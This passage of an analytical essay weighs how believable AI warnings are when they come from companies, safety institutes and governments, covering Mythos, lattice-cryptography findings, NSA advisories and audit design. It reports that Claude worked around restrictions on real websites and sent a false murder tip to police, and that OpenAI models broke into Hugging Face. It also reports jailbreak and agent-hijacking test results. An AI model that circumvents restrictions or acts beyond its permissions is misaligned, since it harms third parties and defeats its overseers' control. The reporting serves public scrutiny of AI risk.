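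Companies that own their software fixed it much faster than volunteers fixed theirs. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic also kept the details of unrepaired flaws secret, withheld the model from the public for two months and then added filters to it. I suspect these precautions mattered somewhat, so anyone judging the warnings fairly should lower their estimate of the danger this year, but by less than the sceptics have.

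The warning about GPT-2 was easier to check because OpenAI eventually released the full model and anyone could see what happened. Nobody outside Anthropic's approved partners has had access to Mythos without filters, so the warning about Mythos may never be tested that way.

### Pushback in court and over incidents

Companies that warn together also risk being accused of collusion. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, arguing that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

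The subscribers and the marketing critics make nearly opposite accusations. The critics say a company warns about AI to sell more of it, while the subscribers' lawsuit says the companies call for a slowdown so that they can compete less and give customers worse products for their money. One accusation or the other could explain almost any statement a company makes about risk.

Whatever the court decides, the suit makes joint warnings riskier for the companies. That could lead them to write separate statements, which are better evidence than a letter they all sign. It could also make lawyers delete the useful parts of warnings, such as a company's account of the conditions under which it would slow down.

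Companies also get criticism for reporting their own failures. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

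This kind of warning deserves the most belief, because it embarrasses the issuer and the owners of the websites can check it. The police didn't dispute it, but they called the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune. If most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, its monitoring is weak, whereas if it noticed early and waited to report, it withheld a warning that it owed to the victim.

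The reaction was reasonable, but a company can avoid it by never searching its records for such incidents. Unless customers and officials also ask the quiet companies what they have found, the criticism will fall mainly on the more honest ones.

### Whom the public believes

Pollsters who measure trust in AI companies rarely ask about warnings. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, published in April 2025, about six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and slightly more had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. It is hard to tell from these answers how credible people find the companies' warnings, because someone who thinks AI companies are reckless might take a warning as a confession or dismiss it as another trick.

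An experiment could separate these reactions. Researchers could show people the same warning about AI and hacking, tell different groups that it came from an AI company, a government agency or a university, and ask how likely they think the danger is. Informal evidence suggests that the source matters. Some commentators who dismissed Anthropic's claims about Mythos as hype treated the British institute's test of the same model with more respect. They may have been reacting to the institute's caution as well as its independence, since it listed the limits of its own test.

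Amodei blames the public's poor opinion of AI mainly on a decades-old distrust of institutions, not on the companies' warnings. In the August 2026 comment that Willison quotes, he also doubted that cheerful advertising would help. Promises that AI will cure cancer have become a cliché, he wrote, and most people find them deceptive, so "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He said it was fair to criticise AI companies, including his own, for not yet delivering on their big promises.

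Amodei has an interest in this view, because the alternative is that his own warnings have hurt his industry. It is still plausible, since people distrusted technology companies long before Anthropic existed. Researchers could test it by comparing people who have heard the companies' warnings with similar people who haven't. If Amodei is right, both groups should distrust AI companies about equally.

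His remedy would probably do less for the credibility of warnings than for the industry's general reputation. A company that cured a cancer would show that its technology works and that it keeps at least some promises. It would also become richer and more influential, with more to lose from rules or bad publicity. The public might then trust its medicines and still wonder what the company stood to gain by calling a model dangerous or safe.

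## How governments and safety institutes warn about AI

Some people who dismissed Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model believed the British institute that tested it, probably in part because the institute has nothing to sell. But the institute has interests too, because it belongs to a ministry that wants a strong AI industry, and it can usually test only the models that companies hand over.

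### How an institute comes to publish a warning

The British and American institutes both began without legal power to make companies submit models for testing. Under voluntary agreements, a company gives testers access, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards switched off to show what the model itself can do. The testers send their findings to the company, which decides whether to fix anything or delay the release. The institute decides how much to tell the public. Since access to the next model depends on the company's goodwill, the testers have a reason to word their findings mildly.

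Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the science and technology department. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, the department presented an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. The department therefore tests Anthropic's models while also seeking its investment and help.

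The institute's report on Mythos is weak evidence that the institute is independent, because it confirmed much of what Anthropic had announced and wanted people to believe. A finding that embarrassed a partner company would be stronger evidence.

The American institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with its outside research partners and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to evaluate American and foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That second task gives CAISI a reason to play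 down the risks of American models, because foreign regulators could cite its warnings.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has the opposite incentive when it tests a Chinese model. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

When testers used a common jailbreak (wording that gets round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

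Anyone can download these DeepSeek models and test them, so a reader doesn't have to trust CAISI about them. In January 2025, an independent test by researchers from Cisco, an American network company, and the University of Pennsylvania also found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's technology. They tried 50 harmful prompts on an earlier version of R1, and it blocked none of them. But some American models had weak safeguards too. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed on 96% of the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 86%, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26%. CAISI's American group contained no model from Meta, and a reader of its report could easily conclude that nationality explains the difference.

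CAISI also mixed safety warnings with sales arguments for American models. It reported that DeepSeek's models scored lower on most tests and that one American model cost 35% less for similar performance. Those may be good reasons to buy American, but a worse or more expensive product isn't a danger to the public. Some independent evidence has since supported the claim that Chinese models trail. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones, most of which are Chinese.

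### The accusation of copying

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competitors.

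Much of the public evidence comes from the companies that say they are the victims. In February 2026 Anthropic, which alone has the logs, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek, so by its own figures the scale of the three companies' conduct differed greatly.

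The accused have replied in part. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in 2025, the company's researchers wrote that they had not trained it on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages, including some written by AI. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July 2026. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

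Independent tests can't show where a model's ability came from, because they measure only how good it is. Odd similarities in wording between models help little, because a model could pick them up from the large amount of AI-written text now on the web. The advisory is decent evidence that distillation happened, since the agencies would be embarrassed if it hadn't and the Chinese defence partly concedes it. It is much weaker evidence of how much distillation matters, because the agencies would have reason to stress it either way. The alternative explanation is that Chinese engineers are skilled and American export controls haven't held them back enough.

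### The cryptography that Anthropic published

Between 30 November and 2 December 2026, the public heard about two sets of discoveries in cryptography, and many people confused them. Anthropic published one set, and AI companies had privately told the US government about the other.

The published set concerned the codes meant to replace today's. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the extreme difficulty of finding certain points in lattices, which are regular grids in very many dimensions. Anthropic's models had found a new quantum attack on problems of this type.

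Anthropic showed the results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The same day, a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG judged that the attack didn't break the standards, because it needs far more computation than attacks cryptographers already knew.

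An attack can be a major theoretical advance and still be useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps, where n measures the size of the lattice's building blocks, and a new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ n)². (The 20 and the n/2 are invented, but the general form follows the panel's description.) The new attack's exponent grows far more slowly, so the new attack is faster once n is large enough. At n = 8,192, it takes 2^3380 steps and the old one takes 2^4096. But the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards fix n at 256, where the new attack takes 2^1280 steps and the old one only 2^128. Their stronger versions use more blocks of the same size, so they never reach the sizes at which the new attack is faster. CIRG estimated that the actual attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the weakest versions.

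Outsiders could check much of this. Anthropic published the papers with proofs that a computer can verify, and other experts could estimate the computation required themselves. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography.

Anthropic's negative findings were harder to check. It told the panel that it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers. That is reassuring only if Anthropic searched hard, which outsiders cannot verify. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Those details would also show whether a published success was typical.

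The panel had interests of its own. CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most are academics, but some also have ties to IBM, the investment firm a16z or companies that sell cryptography. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped to design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so he benefits from a verdict that they are still secure. But the panel also said that the attack would probably improve soon and urged NIST to approve alternatives built on different mathematics, which people who were only defending their own designs would have been unlikely to do.

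The panel's launch went badly. On 26 November, *Nature* published a story speculating about a breakthrough. Three days later, CIRG put up a website that listed eminent names and promised a statement. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that there was no public evidence of a practical break. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, found it ironic that people took a mechanism for calm communication as a sign of catastrophe.

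People reasonably saw the launch as evidence of trouble, because leading cryptographers are more likely to form an emergency panel in a hurry if something has broken. A standing panel that commented on every result, including the dull ones, would give away much less by announcing a statement. CIRG could become such a panel.

### The cryptography that nobody published

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US cyber offices also disclosed AI companies' "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The officials added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology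 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call to switch.

Nobody named the affected systems. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". That rarity makes the warning more credible, because a source that seldom warns is less likely to be doing so out of habit.

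| Issuer | What it told the public | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 November | A new quantum attack on lattice problems | The papers and proofs | That it found no better attack with ordinary computers |
| CIRG, 30 November | The attack doesn't break the standards | The reasoning; other experts' estimates | Little |
| US officials, 2 December | Private findings affect some cryptography now in use | The list of methods that the NSA wants removed | What the findings are and how bad they are |
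| NIST, 3 December | It remains confident in the post-quantum standards | The published attack | Its view of the private findings, which it didn't give |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Weaknesses exist but aren't an immediate threat | Whether the companies switch their own systems by mid-2027 | Everything else |

NIST's statement was easy to misread. NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic", apparently meaning the lattice papers, and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST didn't address the private findings. NIST was also judging its own standards. It did admit that the deadlines for retiring older cryptography need another look, which was awkward because it had approved the final version of its report on the changeover, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*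 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), only six weeks earlier.

Politics visibly affected NIST's vocabulary. The agency wrote of rapid advances in "SI", short for super intelligence, because an executive order in September had told federal agencies to use that name for AI. That doesn't suggest that anybody changed the technical findings, but it is a reminder that the people who write them work for the government.

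Without the facts, people pieced together clues, several of which Soghoian collected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic software of the programming language Go, studied which methods the NSA wanted removed. He inferred that the secret finding may be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that somebody had broken P-256, one of those curves, though cryptographers call a code broken long before an attacker could exploit the flaw. These clues support each other only if Schneier's source wasn't repeating an inference like Valsorda's. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

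Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised everyone to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. A large American company got a briefing, while a hospital abroad got a warning that didn't say which cryptographic system to replace. This comes close to the double standard that caused anger after the Lockerbie bombing, because officials had warned embassy staff but not passengers. The officials have a better excuse this time, since naming the weak system could tell attackers which system to attack.

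The official reassurance deserves little weight on its own. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated effort to calm people after bitcoin plunged and the shares of security firms soared. A US official said that "bank accounts are not being drained". If officials would give such reassurance in 95% of cases where a flaw was minor and, to prevent panic, in 80% where it was serious, a reader who thought a serious flaw 10% likely should lower that only to about 9%. The careful phrase "immediate and widespread" also leaves room for a threat that is immediate but narrow, such as a foreign spy agency reading a few valuable messages.

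The companies' stated plans are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they were moving up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. Switching early is expensive, and it is consistent with a weakness that is serious but not yet exploitable. The two companies also found weaknesses separately, which makes an error less likely. However, their statement does not independently confirm the government's, because they had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when".

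### Who should slow the research

The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that the NSA had also asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research, and that all three had done so. One said Anthropic paused in October. The sources said the agency was considering security clearances for researchers and a rule giving it a first look at important findings. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention a pause in their joint statement. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every company had agreed to one.

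According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The NSA may also want a first look so that it can use a weakness before anybody repairs it. So its two messages deserve different treatment. When it urges everyone to abandon weak codes, it risks losing some of its own ability to eavesdrop, because foreign networks can follow the same advice. This is the sort of warning a reluctant source gives, although the agency addressed it first to America's own secret networks. The NSA gives up nothing when it asks others to keep quiet and show it their results.

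Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports holding back dangerous details while people prepare defences, but argues against slowing honest research. She thinks nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown wouldn't stop an adversary from finding the same flaws. *Fortune* disclosed above the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption. Readers can still judge her argument without trusting her, because it doesn't rely on anything only she has seen.

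The argument over a pause depends on how soon someone else would rediscover the flaws. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third laboratory could do so soon. But even a six-month pause is useful if it keeps an attack from rivals until the main systems have switched. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser with approval, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". A company might sincerely hold both views, or it might not want to quarrel with either its researchers or the NSA.

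### Warnings that came late or never came

Warnings that officials suppress are hard to document because successful suppression leaves no record. The clearest recent case is a report that NIST wrote but never published. It covered an exercise at a security conference in Virginia in October 2024, where teams of researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. WIRED reported in August 2025 that this was one of several AI documents NIST had held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

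WIRED relied on people familiar with the matter, some of them anonymous, and its account doesn't describe an order from above. If the account is right, officials guessed what their next bosses would dislike and kept quiet in advance, much as a good adviser in Morris's model hides unwelcome information. A search for written instructions would miss this kind of self-censorship.

The cryptography warning was late, but the reason is less clear. VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had discussed the findings since the summer and kept them secret for months. Developers normally get 90 days to fix an ordinary software flaw before it is made public, so taking a few months over a weakness in the internet's basic codes isn't scandalous. The NSA went public sooner than even the companies expected, possibly because of rumours.

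Anthropic had another reason to prefer a later date. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to a photo caption in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026). If the Reuters source is right about the October pause, Anthropic knew about the private findings before the listing, and the public learned of them two weeks after it. No published document shows that the listing influenced the timing, and the government had its own reasons for secrecy. The company's prospectus would at least show what it told investors about the research.

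VandeHei also makes a broader claim that matters more, if it is true. He writes that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The public knows about the June order against Anthropic's Fable, but not which other models worried officials, or why. If he is right, the government has been judging some AI systems too dangerous to release without telling the public what the danger was. VandeHei doesn't name the models or his sources, so the claim is unconfirmed and needs following up. He himself thinks the government's handling of the cryptography findings was smart and proactive.

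### A report that many governments share

Involving many governments can limit the influence of any one of them. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Around 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel, who could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the content. The report describes evidence without recommending policies.

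Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. This gives each government a chance to weaken a sentence, but none can easily disown the summary afterwards. Governments can't edit the AI report this way, and they can reject it more easily. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026, as Bengio confirmed to TIME magazine. The report was still published, which is a point in favour of its design, but it no longer had the backing of the country with the leading AI companies.

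Reports with many authors tend to be worded cautiously. On whether people could lose control of AI, the first edition reported that some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. That is honest, but a minister wondering whether to worry would have learned mainly that experts disagree. The passages on which such a mixed group agrees are more useful, because a claim that survives so many reviewers with different interests is less likely to serve any one of them.

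The report is also slow. Its first edition covers evidence collected up to early December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced much better results from its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team began issuing shorter updates in October 2025, but even those would have been too slow in the week of the cryptography warnings, when people needed an answer within hours.

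The people and institutions behind the International AI Safety Report also have interests of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known advocates of stronger safeguards against advanced AI, so a sceptic can reasonably ask whether he affects which risks get space. The report covers only general-purpose AI. This leaves out many specialised systems, including those in much military equipment, and governments that buy that equipment have little reason to object.

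## What makes a conflicted issuer believable

Audiences will rarely hear an AI warning from someone with no stake. Even the International AI Safety Report depends on people with interests. Issuers therefore need other ways to make their warnings believable, and the easiest is to admit the conflict.

### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps if listeners can judge how much it has biased the advice, and if disclosure doesn't make the adviser behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found problems with both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes their experiment in detail.

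The 147 students were either advisers or guessers. Guessers estimated the value of six jars of coins, but saw each jar for only ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser to read. Guessers in all three groups earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers in one group did too, but those in the other two earned more when the guess was too high. Guessers in only one of those two groups saw this disclosed, in large bold type under the advice.

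| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4. Guessers discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, and their errors grew by about 30%. They earned less than guessers who weren't told of the conflict, and their advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

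Cain suggests two reasons why the advisers got worse. Some may have expected listeners to discount the advice and exaggerated to make up for it. Others may have felt less guilty about misleading people who "have been warned". Listeners also can't easily ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Telling them the suggestion came from somebody trying to push their answer up, or down, made no significant difference.

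The coin experiment has a weakness. Students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth. By luck, the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but those guessers still did worse because their individual guesses were more scattered. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices, kept the same partner for four rounds and had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Sunita Sah repeated that experiment in 2019, and advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, counts the repeat as successful. Neither experiment found much effect on listeners' estimates, but their combined results showed that disclosure cost listeners money.

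Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, for example when listeners can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, because advisers often gave values outside the range they knew to be possible. Most conflicted professionals are sincere and could defend their advice. The article declares no conflicts of interest, although Cain defends his own experiments in it. Disclosure may also weaken other restraints. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that concern for reputation curbed self-serving advice only when the conflict was not disclosed.

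AI companies are closer to Cain's deniable advisers than to obvious liars, because a company can pick a convenient probability from the wide range it could honestly believe. Their main conflict is also already public, so disclosing it in a warning would tell readers little. Disclosure should be more useful for interests that readers can't see, such as an evaluator's shares or a researcher's grant, and it may even lead people to give those interests up. *Nothing to Declare*, which reports three experiments with real money, found that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. A member of an expert panel can do that by selling shares, but an AI company can't stop selling AI.

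Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but could feel more obliged to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser wanted. A person reading an open letter probably feels little of this pressure, though a minister meeting a chief executive in person might feel more.

### The WHO and swine flu

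In most of these experiments, nobody reveals a hidden conflict. The World Health Organization fared worse, because others revealed its advisers' ties. On 11 June 2009 it declared H1N1 swine flu a pandemic, which triggered governments' contracts to buy vaccine. Most people who caught the virus didn't need hospital care, and a year later governments were getting out of those contracts and storing unused antiviral drugs.

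*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, examined who had advised the WHO. Fred Hayden wrote the WHO's 2004 guidance on antivirals, which told countries considering the drugs to stockpile them in advance. He confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. He said participants had filled in forms declaring their interests, and two other contributors to the guidance had openly declared industry ties in medical journals. But the WHO published none of these interests with its guidance. It also kept secret the names of nearly all 16 members of the Emergency Committee that advised it on declaring a pandemic, saying it wanted to protect them from outside influence.

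Margaret Chan, then head of the WHO, replied that commercial interests had never entered her decision-making, "not for one second" (Mara, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, 2010). An expert review that the WHO had commissioned largely supported her. The reviewers found no evidence of attempted or actual commercial influence (WHO, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies*, 2011). If anything, the WHO had delayed the pandemic declaration until the virus was plainly spreading in several regions. Five committee members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts, and the WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.

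The WHO had an interest in that verdict, and Cohen and Carter had already questioned the reviewers' independence. Thirteen of the 29 original reviewers were on the WHO's roster of experts for health emergencies. One of them, John Mackenzie, had chaired the Emergency Committee whose advice was under review, though he later left the review. Still, the report is hard to dismiss as a whitewash, because it lists many failings, including the secrecy, which "paradoxically fed suspicions", and the late, unsystematic handling of conflicts of interest. The reviewers also thought the early alarm was reasonable. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals in the first months, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died.

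It is unclear how much the episode damaged the WHO's credibility. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the same 602 people in French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009 and spring 2010. Trust fell in seven of eight institutions, and fell most for the WHO, the drug industry and medical organisations. Suspicion about industry ties could explain this pattern, but so could the mild pandemic and a vaccination campaign that many people doubted. The second survey ran from March to June 2010, so most answers probably came too early to reflect the BMJ article of 4 June, though politicians were already making the accusation. Even after the fall, people trusted the WHO more than any other institution on the list except medical organisations.

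The change in France was larger. According to *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination* (2013), the share of adults with unfavourable attitudes to vaccination in general rose from 9.6% in 2005 to 38.2% in 2010. The surveys can't separate the effect of conflicts of interest from everything else that happened in those five years.

Openness might not have saved the WHO's reputation in 2009. Its vaccine advisory group published summaries of members' interests, and journalists abused the members anyway, partly because they confused the group with the secret committee. But the committee's secrecy made an innocent explanation hard to believe. An AI institute that hides who sits on its panels runs the same risk, especially if its warning triggers purchases from companies the panel members advise.

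### Costly action and broken promises

A company can back a warning by giving up something it would rather keep, such as revenue. Suppose a company that believes its model is dangerous would delay the release 60% of the time, while a company that doesn't would delay only 10% of the time because it would lose so much revenue. An audience that starts out 50% confident that the company believes its warning should become 86% confident when it sees a delay. If a delay would lose it little revenue, a company that didn't believe its warning might delay half the time, and the same delay would raise the audience's confidence only to 55%.

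The limited release of Mythos persuaded fewer people than it might have because outsiders couldn't see what it cost Anthropic. An independent accountant could have examined the company's spare computing capacity in confidence and published a one-line finding. Listed companies also have to publish accounts and can be punished for misleading investors in them, so Anthropic's claims to have given up sales should be easier to check in future.

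Companies also promise costly action in advance, and critics accuse them of breaking several of these promises. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible for it never received that computing power. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talks with Dario Amodei that the company had a policy of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its rivals' models. Some employees later said that the policy had been a strategy at the time and never a commitment. Critics also say that Anthropic quietly removed promises from its written safety policy, including one to define the next level of danger before training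 models at the current one.

An investor's memory of a conversation is weaker evidence of a dropped promise than a published sentence that later disappears. A company can have good reasons to change a safety policy, since a rule written in 2023 may make no sense for the models of 2026. But if it can drop a promise without telling anyone, making the promise commits it to very little. Companies could fix part of this by keeping every old version of a policy online and announcing each weakening, with the reason, as prominently as they announced the original.

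Broken promises come to light partly because former staff talk about them. In 2024 the public learned that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used severance agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company or mentioning the restriction. Both companies then backed down. Clauses like these make a company's statements about safety less credible, even if every statement is true, because they silence some of the people who would expose a false one.

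### Outside verification

An outside evaluator can check a claim that the public can't, but the company often chooses and pays the evaluator. Cain describes how a similar arrangement failed in auditing. By 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose hundreds of millions of dollars in overstated profits before Enron went bankrupt in 2001.

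Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with several hundred factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors reported many readings just inside the legal limit. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. AI is also harder to measure than factory pollution, which makes a biased audit easier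 to defend.

The evaluator also needs the company's staff to be free to talk to it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) had reported that OpenAI dismissed three researchers and that some of the material they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

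On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

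Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three researchers shared and what the rules said. Both accounts could be partly right, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. But even if OpenAI is entirely right, the dismissals will probably make evaluators' work harder, because employees who don't know exactly what they may share have a reason to tell METR less. The three researchers feared this effect. A company could reduce it by writing down, before an investigation starts, which staff may speak to the evaluator without a manager present, and on what subjects.

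That same autumn, the White House asked for much more outside checking. On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

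The order of those dates is odd, because the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled and could pick firms that expect to interpret them leniently. The commitments are also voluntary, and a company that hires its own auditor can replace one it dislikes. The factory experiment suggests a better design, in which the six companies pay into a common fund and somebody else assigns the auditors and repeats some of their tests. The auditors would also need the right to publish without the company's approval, because the public can't learn anything from the absence of a bad report if the company can block one.

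### Criteria fixed in advance

An issuer that announces in advance what will make it warn or stop has less room to choose a convenient moment. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), AI companies would agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

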